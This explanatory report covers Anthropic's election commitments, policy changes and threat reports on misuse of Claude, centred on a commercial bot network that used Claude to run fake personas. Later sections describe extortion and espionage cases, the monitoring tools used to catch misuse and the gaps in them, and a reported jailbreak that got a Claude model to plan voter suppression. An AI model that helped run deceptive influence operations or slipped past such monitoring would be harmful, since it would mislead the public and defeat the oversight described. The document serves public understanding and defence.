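# Anthropic's 2025 threat reports on the misuse of Claude, including influence operations

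## What had Anthropic promised about elections and misuse?

Claude is an AI model that answers typed requests with text, computer code or analysis. Its maker, Anthropic, is an American AI company that describes its work as safety and research. Anthropic sells access to Claude through its own app and through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Some customers have misused Claude, and Anthropic published three reports about them in 2025. The first, titled March 2025 but published on 23 April, described a commercial network of political bot accounts. The second, published in August, covered cybercrime and fraud, and the third, published in November, covered an espionage campaign.

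A threat report is a company's public account of misuse it found on its own service and how it responded. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was publishing them by 2024. These reports usually describe a threat actor, the person or group behind a malicious operation. Some offer an attribution, a judgement about who that actor is, with a stated level of confidence. Some also list indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a web domain or a file's digital fingerprint, that let others look for the same attacker.

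An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to shape public opinion or politics, often through fake accounts. Each fake account usually has a persona, an invented identity with a name, views and a writing style. An operation can deceive people even when its posts are true. A hundred invented citizens who praise a real politician for things the politician did still mislead the public about who is speaking and how many people agree. Language models suit this work because they write cheaply in many voices and languages.

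### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023, Anthropic and six other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight, most of which concern the testing, security and description of models and have little to do with policing customers. The companies agreed to "red-team" their models, attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses, and to test for risks including misuse. They agreed in general terms to empower their trust and safety teams, which enforce the rules of use, and they agreed to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about safety risks and attempts to get around safeguards.

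Under the commitment on public reporting, the companies promised to publish a report with each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limits, its safety tests and the uses it was and was not fit for. They did not promise to tell the public who had misused a model already on sale. The commitments that mention particular models applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released. The pledge to share information comes closest to a threat report, but the information goes to other companies and governments. The companies intended all eight commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground.

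### The AI Elections Accord

The next pledge was about elections specifically. On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on international security, technology companies announced the AI Elections Accord. Anthropic signed it, as did Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. In the text, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), the signatories committed themselves to eight steps "through 2024":

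1. develop technology against deceptive election content, such as watermarks and detection tools;
2. assess their models for the risk of producing it;
3. try to detect it on their distribution platforms;
4. respond appropriately to what they detect there;
5. share good practice, and explore sharing tools and technical signals, across the industry;
6. be transparent with the public about how they deal with it;
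7. keep talking to civil society groups and academics;
8. support public awareness.

The signatories defined deceptive AI election content as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that either fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. The definition does not include written text. A generous reader might stretch the part about voting information to cover a false text message about polling hours, but grammatically that part also describes audio, video and images.

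Anthropic had signed an accord about a type of content that its product could not make. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (October 2024) lists text-only output among the company's safeguards because Claude could not produce election deepfakes. The accord's wording does not cover a fake account with an invented name that uses Claude to write posts saying a minister is doing a good job, since the account fakes no real person's voice and gives no wrong polling date. The signatories also left out models intended primarily for business-to-business use, which arguably excludes part of Anthropic's API business.

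A threat report could still serve two of the accord's eight steps. Under the fifth, companies were to explore ways of sharing technical signals after incidents, and indicators of compromise are such signals. Under the sixth, they were to inform the public about what they had done. But both steps use the same narrow definition, and both expired at the end of 2024, almost four months before Anthropic's first report. A 2025 report on text-writing personas could therefore serve the accord's purpose but could hardly fulfil or breach its terms.

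### Anthropic's own election posts

Anthropic promised more on its own than it did in Munich. On the day of the accord, it published *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024), which bans using Claude for political campaigning or lobbying. Candidates could not use Claude to build chatbots that posed as them, and nobody could use it for targeted political campaigns. Anthropic wrote that it was already using software it had built to detect and try to stop such abuse, including influence operations. It would warn users caught misusing Claude. In extreme cases it would suspend their access, after a human had reviewed the case to guard against false positives.

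The post also said that the company had been testing Claude since 2023 with requests that broke its rules, such as requests for voter suppression tactics. It had built automated measures of how well the model resisted producing disinformation or profiling voters.

Near the end of the post, under the heading "We expect to be surprised", Anthropic wrote that it expected people to use AI in 2024 in ways its developers had not foreseen. It said it was building methods to spot such uses and would "communicate openly and frankly about what we discover." This is the nearest thing to a promise of threat reports in any of these documents, but Anthropic set no date, format or threshold for disclosure. Read strictly, the promise covers only unanticipated uses. That excludes ordinary influence operations, which the same post names as something the detection systems were there to catch. Most readers would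 probably take it more broadly, as a promise not to withhold bad news.

The October post, published four weeks before the US presidential election, added some detail on enforcement. Anthropic described improving its tools for detecting coordinated behaviour, altering prompts on its consumer site, auditing how customers used its API, and working with Amazon and Google, whose cloud services also sell Claude. Neither post gave an example of an operation Anthropic had caught or the number of accounts it had suspended. The company still publishes posts before elections, most recently *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026).

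### The Brennan Center's assessment

A year after the accord was signed, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reviewed what had come of it. Its analysts looked at three occasions on which companies could have reported progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and the Center's own request in December. They rated each answer against the eight commitments, then kept a company's best rating on each. Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) presents the results without independent checks of the companies' claims. The methodology appendix, Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), states that the analysts assumed good faith and accepted what companies wrote as truthful.

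Anthropic answered Warner and contributed to the website update. It did not reply to the Brennan Center's own request, which twelve of the 27 signatories answered. Overall, the Center found that Anthropic had met four commitments, partly met three and not met one. The reasons given here are summarised from the Center's evaluation sheets.

| Commitment | Rating | What the Center found in Anthropic's answers |
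|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | Partly met | Automated detection mentioned, but not how it works; no tool for tracing the origin of content |
| 2. Assessing models | Met | Red-teaming and election tests, with a published method |
| 3. Detection | Met | Automated detection, flagging of election queries, a way for users to report violations |
| 4. Response | Met | Rules against campaign use and impersonation, suspensions, links to official voting information |
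| 5. Industry cooperation | Partly met | Contact with "other companies", without specifics |
| 6. Transparency | Met | Test results made public in June 2024 |
| 7. Civil society | Partly met | Contact with US groups, policymakers and the European Commission, with little detail |
| 8. Public awareness | Not met | Nothing in either answer |

"Not met" also covers cases where a company gave no information. Anthropic received this rating for public awareness, and Brennan Center analysts use its silence on the subject in its reply to Warner as their example. For transparency, the letter to Warner alone had earned Anthropic only "partly met", but the company ended up with a good rating because it had since published quantitative evaluations of its model. Those evaluations show the public how Claude behaves in tests, but not what customers had tried to do with it.

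Sen. Mark Warner had already pointed out that gap in August 2024, when his office released the companies' replies in *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024). He credited many of the companies with clear policies but saw a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". He was also deeply concerned that the industry had no robust, standard way of sharing information. He directed both criticisms at the signatories as a group.

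The Brennan Center published its ratings on 13 February 2025, ten weeks before Anthropic's first threat report. It rated only what companies had written about their efforts under a pledge for 2024, so its ratings are useful as a baseline for the 2025 reports but not as evidence for or against them. At the start of 2025, Anthropic had described its enforcement in general terms and had been vague about cooperation with other companies. Outsiders could examine its tests of the model, since it had published the method and released some of the automated evaluations, but they had to take its account of how it policed customers largely on trust. The Brennan Center found that it was often impossible to verify what signatories reported, and blamed the accord, which provided for no audits and no agreed measures of progress.

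### The Usage Policy before and after September 2025

Anthropic's rules for customers, now called the Usage Policy, stayed in force after the accord lapsed. Of the company's promises, this policy applies most directly to influence operations, and Anthropic has rewritten it several times.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force when the February 2024 post appeared, barred all users from "coordinated inauthentic behavior or disinformation campaigns". It banned campaigning and lobbying in a separate list addressed to businesses. From 6 June 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) extended that ban to everyone and gave more detail. It prohibited using Claude to lobby officials or to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". It addressed fake personas under a different heading, on misinformation.

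Taken literally, the 2024 rule prohibited a student's persuasive essay on rent control. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), announced on 15 August 2025 and effective on 15 September, Anthropic said it was changing the rule because users had complained that the blanket approach limited legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic would now prohibit only uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved voter and campaign targeting. The new policy allowed honest advocacy but prohibited political movements that misrepresented their source or scale, as well as mass automated messages to voters that hid their artificial origin.

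Neowin, a technology news site, described this as Anthropic easing up, and the new promise is arguably weaker. A partisan post was itself a violation under the old rule, but now someone has to establish deception. A single request rarely shows deception, because a campaign volunteer and someone running a fake account may use identical words to ask for the same comment. The evidence lies in the pattern across many requests, or outside Claude, where the posts appear. The timing also invites suspicion. Anthropic relaxed the rule less than four months after disclosing the bot network. In the announcement, it cited that first threat report as grounds for stricter rules on hacking but did not mention it in the passage on politics. Other companies have kept broader limits. OpenAI, for example, restricts individualized or segmented campaign messages even when a human reviews them before they go out.

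However, the rule that Anthropic dropped was never the most important one for influence operations. Separate clauses banned covert networks or fake personas in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so the change gave operators of bot accounts no new permission. The dropped rule had given Anthropic a convenient second ground for acting, but it also forbade a good deal of ordinary political speech. Dropping it weakened the promise for campaigns that operate openly and left it about the same for fake accounts, although enforcement now depends more on detecting deception.

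Anthropic had barred targeted political campaigns in some form since 2023, but the separate clause on voter targeting that it wrote in 2025 lasted only fourteen months. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, pointed out that the clause against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" is gone from the version that took effect on 12 November 2026. By contrast, Anthropic gathered its scattered rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into a single section covering both political and commercial deception, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Under Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, customers may not run fake personas to mislead people about how widely a view is held, build tools for others who do, or market any of this as a service. Since 2024, the policy has also allowed Anthropic to tailor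 the restrictions by contract for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

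## What was the "influence-as-a-service" network?

In April 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bot network of more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook that was, as far as the company could tell, run as a business. One operator used the accounts to push political messages for clients in several countries, none of them the United States. Anthropic called this "influence-as-a-service", meaning an influence operation run for several paying clients. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the case briefly. *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms*, by Anthropic researchers Ken Lebedev, Alex Moix and Jacob Klein, describes it at greater length, and The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, summarised that paper.

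Anthropic inferred that the network was a commercial service because the operator kept a separate set of political messages for each client, and the clients' aims had little to do with one another. Influence for hire already existed. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) notes that in 2024 Meta had linked 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts to STOIC, an Israeli firm that also used AI. The network Anthropic found was smaller, but Anthropic considered the job the operator gave Claude to be new.

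### The campaigns

Lebedev, Moix and Klein identified at least four campaigns. The Hacker News listed these themes:

- **United Arab Emirates:** the accounts promoted the country as a place to do business and criticised European regulation.
- **Europe:** they talked to European audiences about energy security.
- **Iran:** they addressed Iranian audiences on cultural identity.
- **Albania:** they supported Albanian figures, and they criticised opposition figures in a European country that the article leaves unnamed.
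- **Kenya:** they promoted development projects and political figures.

The themes can't be clearly divided among four clients. The material on the Emirates, European energy and Iran could have been made for one client with several audiences or as three separate jobs. The accounts generally took moderate positions, which makes them harder to spot than accounts that rant.

Neither Anthropic's post nor The Hacker News's summary links any campaign to an election. Kenya's next general election was more than two years away. Albania is the only case where the timing suggests a possible link. It elected a new parliament on 11 May 2025, 18 days after Anthropic published its post, so praise for Albanian politicians that spring could easily have been electioneering.

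Independent monitors did find fake accounts active in that election. *Social Media Monitoring* (Likmeta and Voko, 2025) covers the election campaign and was written for International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. It describes a Facebook page called "Team Edi Rama", after the prime minister, which had 6,600 followers but 4.6 million video views. Many of the accounts that liked, shared and commented on its posts appeared to come from Vietnam and other countries in Southeast Asia. Similar accounts flooded the comments on a live interview with Rama on 9 May.

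Little evidence connects the two findings. Likmeta and Voko described large numbers of accounts that inflated a page's numbers, and they suspected "human bot networks", meaning people doing the clicking, whereas Anthropic described invented individuals who kept up long-running contact with real users. Anthropic had also banned its operator before the 9 May interview, although the operator could have continued with another company's model.

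### What Claude did

The operator created a persona for each account, with its own political leanings, and stored it as a structured record in JSON, a text format that software can read and update. In a passage that The Hacker News quoted, Lebedev, Moix and Klein explained that this let the operator track each persona's attributes, past engagement and themes across many accounts at once. Software that calls a language model has to send any information the model needs, so without the record, a persona's biography might change from one day to the next.

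According to Anthropic, the operator used Claude to create and maintain the personas, to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post, to write replies in the right language, and to write prompts for image generators and assess the resulting images. If a user accused an account of being a bot, the account was supposed to reply with humour or sarcasm.

Suppose a man in a European city complains on X that his heating bill has doubled. The operator's software picks up the post and sends it to Claude with the record of one persona, say a retired engineer who worries about energy supplies and is polite to strangers. Claude first decides whether the engineer would react at all, because real people scroll past most of what they see and an account that answers everything soon looks automated. Claude may choose a comment if the record includes a joke the engineer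 shared with this man last month, or only a like if the two have never interacted.

If Claude chooses to comment, it writes a few sentences in the man's language and the engineer's voice, sympathising about the bill and mentioning in passing the client's point about secure supplies. It may add a prompt for a picture. The software publishes the comment and updates the engineer's record, so the engineer can refer back to the exchange next time. The software also sends Claude the same post with the record of a second persona, a student with other interests, and Claude decides that the student should ignore it.

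People who worry about AI and propaganda usually think of AI writing the comments. In older operations, staff also had to read the feed and judge which account should respond, to whom and how. That takes time, which limits how many believable characters one person can play. The operator had handed much of this judgement to Claude, which is why Anthropic called Claude an "orchestrator" rather than a writer.

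Calling Claude an "orchestrator" is fair, though the word can overstate its role. In a typical decision, Claude picked one of four actions for a character whose politics the operator had already set. There is no sign that Claude found the clients, chose the causes or planned the campaigns, and Anthropic itself described the pattern as semi-autonomous. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers described covert operations on their own service as "evolution, not revolution", as quoted by Security Boulevard. The Anthropic case mostly fits that description, since fake characters maintained over a long time are an old technique. But letting a model decide when accounts post is a bigger change than using it to polish their text, and it would let a small team run far more accounts.

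### How Anthropic found the network

The deception is visible only across many requests, so no single request about the heating bill would have exposed the operator. Anthropic says it found and investigated the network using human investigators and three kinds of tool, which handle this problem in different ways.

The first is the classifier, an automated screening model that flags likely violations. Classifiers check users' messages to Claude, and Claude's answers before or after delivery. They are cheap to run on a large scale, but each one typically reduces an exchange to a score. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described the limits of this approach in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025). When a user asks Claude to click a button on a website, the click looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers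 with fake clicks.

Their remedy, hierarchical summarization, works in two stages. A model first condenses each exchange into a short structured summary of what the user wanted and what happened. It then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern, any likely harm and the exchanges that best illustrate it. A human reviewer reads the report and, if it suggests misuse, checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues had built the system to monitor "computer use", a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by itself. In their tests, reviewers judged 96 per cent of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to tell whether harm had occurred. The second-stage reports, which matter more for detecting a bot network, were harder to score because they contain broader inferences.

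Clio analyses conversations across many users instead of examining one user closely. According to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the tool extracts features such as the topic from each conversation and groups similar conversations together. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details. Analysts can explore the groups on a map without reading the conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the right categories with 94 per cent accuracy. Anthropic had already used Clio to uncover and ban a coordinated set of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines.

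Anthropic credited these methods jointly and did not say which one first detected the network. Hierarchical summarization seems better suited to finding a single operator. To protect privacy, Clio's standard design discards any group of conversations that comes from only one or a few accounts, and this operator may have run all 100 fake people on X and Facebook from one Anthropic account. Tamkin and colleagues' published results also exclude API customers, and the operator's automated setup suggests API access. Clio could still have played a major part, because Anthropic may configure it differently for investigations.

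Anthropic described its intelligence team as a "safety net" for harms that its standard detection had not caught, so the network had probably evaded routine screening for some time. Anthropic's post gives no start date for the operation and no count of the requests Claude answered. The case is good evidence that Anthropic can find a disguised operation, but it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic finds such operations or how many it misses.

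Anthropic banned the Claude accounts behind the network and said it had used the case to inform its wider controls, but it did not describe any particular change. Such a ban cuts off the operator's access to Claude but does not affect the fake accounts, which only X and Meta can remove. The post does not mention alerting either company. Anthropic's later reports are more explicit about sharing information. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, Anthropic wrote that it had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

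### Did the network influence anyone?

The main figure is that the network's accounts "engaged with tens of thousands of authentic social media accounts". If that means 20,000 to 90,000, each of the network's about 100 personas engaged with roughly 200 to 900 real accounts, which an enthusiastic human user could do in a few months.

More importantly, the figure counts what the fake accounts did, including likes and any comments that nobody read. It does not measure how many people noticed the personas, followed them, answered them or changed their minds. Showing persuasion would require comparing the views of people who had encountered the personas with those of similar people who had not, and Anthropic did not claim to have done this.

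Anthropic could see from its own systems what the operator's software sent to Claude and what Claude sent back. This included the posts under consideration, the decisions and probably some of the replies, since the persona records included past engagement. It did not necessarily include how many people saw a comment on Facebook or whether X had already suspended the account, which is information that Meta and X hold. Anthropic reported that no content went viral, so its investigators had some view of the results, but the post does not explain how they got it.

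Earlier research gives some reason to doubt that the network had large effects. A study of the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign around the 2016 US election found that one per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The comparison is loose, because that study concerned people who came across posts in their feeds, whereas the operator Anthropic described was trying to build familiarity with particular users. Months of friendly conversation may affect people differently from repeated slogans.

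For the same reason, the lack of viral posts doesn't settle whether the network was effective. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), a widely used scale published by the Brookings Institution, sorts influence operations into six categories by how far they spread. The lowest is for operations that stay within one community on one platform, and the scale also accounts for whether an operation reaches the mainstream media or prompts a policy response. Based on the published facts, the network Anthropic reported would rank near the bottom. Lebedev, Moix and Klein argued that operations like this one should also be measured by relationship building and community integration. A 2026 conference paper, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, builds on this suggestion by proposing a framework that counts individual exchanges between people and AI as well as reach.

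Reach is a poor measure of an operation that isn't seeking it. Anthropic wrote that the operator "strategically focused" on long-term engagement instead of virality, and the persona records and moderate tone support this. But an operator that wanted its posts to go viral would have looked much the same if they had failed to spread. A firm that sells influence also has a strong incentive to show its clients high interaction counts, and this one may have persuaded its clients more than anyone else.

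The clients remain unknown, and Anthropic did not name them, the operator or any home country. Anthropic wrote that the messages were consistent with what it would expect from state-affiliated campaigns, but that it had "not confirmed this attribution". The messages are weak evidence of state involvement. A government might well pay to have the Emirates praised as a business location, but so might an investment agency, a property developer or a public relations firm.

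No outside source seems to have confirmed Anthropic's account. Neither X nor Meta appears to have said publicly that it found the accounts, and no independent investigation of them has come to light. *Incident 1054*, the case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures and misuse, lists only Anthropic's own report and four press or blog articles about it. Outsiders would have found it hard to do more, because Anthropic's post contains no account names, sample posts or indicators of compromise. The company had little obvious reason to invent an embarrassing story about its own product, so it is reasonable to believe that the operation existed and used Claude roughly as described, though its size and importance are less certain.

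### The report's three other cases

The post also covers three smaller cases, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved in each. A skilled operator used Claude to improve software that collected leaked usernames and passwords for internet-connected security cameras, aiming to break into them. Scammers targeting mainly job seekers in Eastern Europe posed as hiring managers from real companies and asked Claude to rewrite their clumsy English as a native speaker would. A novice programmer used Claude to progress from a simple script to a program with a graphical interface for producing malware that security software would not detect. Anthropic did not confirm that anyone had broken into a camera, defrauded an applicant or deployed the malware. It called all its case studies representative of broader patterns, but it also said that it had picked them because they illustrated new trends clearly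 and that it had left other activity out. They are better read as examples of attempted misuse than as evidence of how common it was.

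## What did Anthropic report next, and did influence operations reappear?

Anthropic published its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) on 27 August. The report is devoted to hacking and fraud, which had been secondary cases in the April 2025 post. None of its ten case studies is an influence operation.

### The August 2025 cases

Anthropic led with a case of data extortion. One criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal stole sensitive records and threatened to publish them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude helped decide which data to take and how much to demand. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

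North Korean workers used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, earning money for the regime in breach of international sanctions. About 80 per cent of their use of Claude was consistent with already having a job. Anthropic concluded that they could not write basic code or communicate professionally without AI. That may overstate their dependence, since people who ask Claude for help with everything may still be able to do some of the work alone.

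A seller based in Britain used Claude to build ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic identified no victims. A Chinese actor who spent nine months attacking Vietnamese targets appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems. Anthropic thought the actor was probably gathering intelligence. It inferred the Chinese link from the actor's language, methods and targets, and named no agency.

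### How the cases came to light

Anthropic found the extortionist and the Vietnam campaign through "ad hoc threat hunting", in which investigators search for misuse without waiting for an alert. It traced the North Korean workers using public reporting and information partners shared privately. A lead from an independent researcher helped it find a romance-scam chatbot with more than 10,000 monthly users. Using Clio, the tool that groups similar conversations, it found a Russian-speaking malware developer. Anthropic did not explain how it discovered four other cases, including the ransomware seller.

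Only one of the ten cases was clearly caught early. In October 2024 a North Korean hacking group opened four Claude accounts. Automated checks banned two of them before the group had sent any prompts, and it abandoned the others. The group had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already linked to North Korea, so even this detection relied partly on their work.

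Anthropic stepped in late in the three cases it put first. The extortionist had already reached 17 organisations, the North Koreans were already drawing salaries, and the ransomware had been on sale since at least January. The Russian-speaking developer's files appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code.

These cases can't show what share of misuse Anthropic caught early, because an account that a filter blocks on its first day rarely makes an interesting case study. But they do show particular gaps. Anthropic started building a classifier for this kind of extortion only after it had found the extortionist. It was more open than in April about warning others, and said in the report's announcement that it had shared technical indicators of the extortion campaign with the authorities.

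### The election tests of April 2026

Anthropic's next report, in November 2025, was about espionage. The company returned to influence operations on 24 April 2026 in *An update on our election safeguards*, which reports test results instead of cases.

The simplest test used 600 prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. A model had to decline the harmful ones and help with the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to every prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8 per cent).

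Anthropic also simulated longer conversations in which a user works towards an influence operation step by step. Sonnet 4.6 scored 90 per cent on these and Opus 4.7 scored 94. Lower scores are to be expected because a deceptive purpose is harder to recognise when the user spreads it over several reasonable requests.

Before launching Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task when their training and safeguards were in place. Anthropic also removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 then completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction. Even so, much of the low completion rate in normal use is evidently due to refusal, not just inability.

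None of these scores measures the share of misuse that Anthropic catches. To calculate that share, Anthropic would need to know how many operations existed, including those nobody noticed. In a test, it knows which requests are harmful because it chose them. It has no such list for real traffic, and real users may ask for things that no tester thought of. For example, in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*, Stokel-Walker (October 2026) reported getting the older Opus 4.6 to produce a plan for discouraging Americans from voting.

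The tests also measure whether Claude refuses requests, not whether investigators notice a pattern of misuse and close the account. An operator can try again after a refusal, and Claude can write 50 harmless-looking posts for someone whom investigators ban the next day.

A high score may not deter a patient operator, who can keep trying. If a model handled 94 per cent of attempts properly and each attempt were independent, someone who made ten attempts would have a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and Anthropic also monitors models in use.

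### Nine operations in September 2026

Influence operations reappeared in Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026, which devoted 40 of its more than 140 pages to them. Anthropic described nine operations and wrote that it had found "larger, more sophisticated" ones since the 2025 bot network. It rated eight of the nine on the six-category Breakout Scale, where One is the lowest. The GTG (Generative Threat Group) numbers in the table are Anthropic's labels for groups that misuse AI.

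| Audience or target | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Scale | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic (GTG-04001) | A Russian speaker working for Politology, an influence group that grew out of the Wagner mercenary company | Daily material for a radio station | Four |
| Readers on six continents (GTG-54002) | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites, more than 300 X accounts, at least 8,913 articles | Two |
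| Malaysia (GTG-84005) | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and worldwide (GTG-24015) | Four people supplying Russian state media | Four Claude accounts | Not rated |
| Iran and abroad (GTG-34001) | People at three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Three Claude accounts, more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms | Three |
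| Rural Bangladesh (GTG-54006) | One person promoting the Awami League, the party ousted in 2024 | 29 Claude accounts, at least 1,500 headlines | Three |
| Iranians at home and abroad (GTG-84006) | People linked to the MEK, an exiled opposition group | At least four staff of the group's media outlets | Two |
| Kenya (GTG-54004) | An unidentified marketer | Posts in batches of 50 | One |
| The Muslim Brotherhood and UN investigators (GTG-84002) | An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |

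The LKM and BBS operations most resemble the 2025 network because both were businesses. Both were larger than that network, which had about 100 accounts, and this time Anthropic named the companies. LKM's sites rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, which suggests that LKM was motivated more by paying customers than by political conviction. The sites also carried 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, mostly favourable to its government. Anthropic suspected that a customer with a stake in the country's conflict with Rwanda was behind them but could not confirm it.

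BBS sold a system for targeting voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Its operators also fabricated dossiers against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views in support of the sitting prime minister's account, but did not say who had commissioned them.

In 2025 Anthropic had said only that the bot network's messages were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns, but in several of the 2026 cases it blamed states outright. The evidence was strongest for Iran, where the users named their employers in conversation with Claude, produced documents with official branding, and in some cases held posts that public sources confirmed. Anthropic linked the Emirati operation to government officials "with high confidence". Its evidence included a file of standing instructions that named senior officials as the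 intended recipients of the work, which is better evidence of whom the operator hoped to please than of who gave the orders.

Claude's work had also changed. In 2025 it decided when each fake citizen should like or comment on a post, while many of the later operators used it more for office work. In Bangui, the Central African capital, the Russian speaker had it draft contracts that required radio employees to be loyal to the president and to Russia, then advise on whom to fire. The Iranian institutions used it to write campaign plans and doctrine manuals.

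The MEK-linked operators came closest to the earlier network's long-running contact with real people, but they impersonated a real activist. They had Claude imitate him in political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know. They also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, some with arrest histories. The possible harm to those people depends little on how many others saw the group's posts.

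Claude refused some of the worst requests, but the operation continued. Claude would not name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, which the operator wanted so that security forces would target them. It also objected to one of the Malaysian dossiers as material for political defamation.

### How early did Anthropic stop them, and how far did they reach?

Outsiders tipped Anthropic off about two of the nine cases. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the mercenary group, told Anthropic about the operation in Bangui, and OpenAI passed on information that led to the Kenyan marketer. Anthropic credited its own detection or investigations for the other seven.

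Anthropic argued that it can often act before an operation starts, because it sees operators planning and writing before social media companies see any posts. In all nine cases, though, it also found related material that had already been published or broadcast. It said that it had disrupted LKM's network "early", meaning before the sites had won a real audience, but the network had already published nearly 9,000 articles.

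Most of the material drew little or no genuine engagement. The Kenyan posts circulated only among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. The operation in Bangui got the highest rating because a radio station broadcast its content daily and local news outlets also carried it. One Telegram post by the people supplying Russian state media had about 2,000 views, while other text reached live television. Anthropic found more broadly that operations spread furthest when state media carried them, which depends more on access to broadcasting than on using AI.

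The ratings are an improvement on 2025, when Anthropic gave only a count of the accounts that the network had engaged with, but they are uneven. Anthropic put the Malaysian operation in Category Two because it used several platforms but showed no sign of reaching authentic communities. It put the Bangladeshi one in Category Three, although it found no evidence that those videos had reached a wider audience either. Anthropic also described the Emirati case inconsistently. It wrote in its list of trends that someone had delivered ghost-written testimony in a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but wrote in the case study that it could not confirm whether any of the testimony had reached its intended audience.

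Even a consistent rating would measure how far content spread, not whether it persuaded anyone. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

### Did Anthropic publish "regularly"?

In August 2025 Anthropic said that it planned to continue "releasing reports like this regularly". It set no interval. In September 2026 it listed its previous threat reports as those of March, August and November 2025, which gives this timetable:

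| Published | Main subject | Time since the last report | Influence operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 (titled March) | Political bot network | – | 1 |
| 27 August 2025 | Cybercrime and fraud | 4 months | 0 |
| November 2025 | Espionage | Under 3½ months | 0 |
| 10 September 2026 | Seven kinds of misuse | About 10 months | 9 |

Anthropic published its 2025 reports "regularly" by any ordinary meaning of the word. The gap of about ten months that followed fits that description poorly, though the next report was several times longer than the 25-page report of August 2025. More than sixteen months passed before Anthropic reported a new influence operation.

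Operators remained active in the meantime. LKM registered its web domains in mid-2025, and on 11 September its sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Before Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of a Russian state news network, spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu.

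The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards. By that account, Anthropic stopped the former editor at least two months after Moldovans voted, and told the public nearly a year after the vote. It could not have reported operations it had not yet found, and it may have warned other companies privately much sooner. But the lack of influence cases in its August and November 2025 reports does not show how many operations were under way.

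### The US midterms of November 2026

The September report appeared eight weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November. Of the nine operations, Anthropic described only LKM's as focusing on the United States, along with Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

In October, Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.002 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, included requests that broke its election integrity rules. That is at most about five conversations in the sample, too few for a precise estimate. About 0.51 per cent of conversations concerned elections or voting, so if all the violations were among those, roughly one in 250 election conversations broke the rules. The 0.002 per cent figure excludes the API and Claude Code, which the Bangladeshi and Malaysian operators had used.

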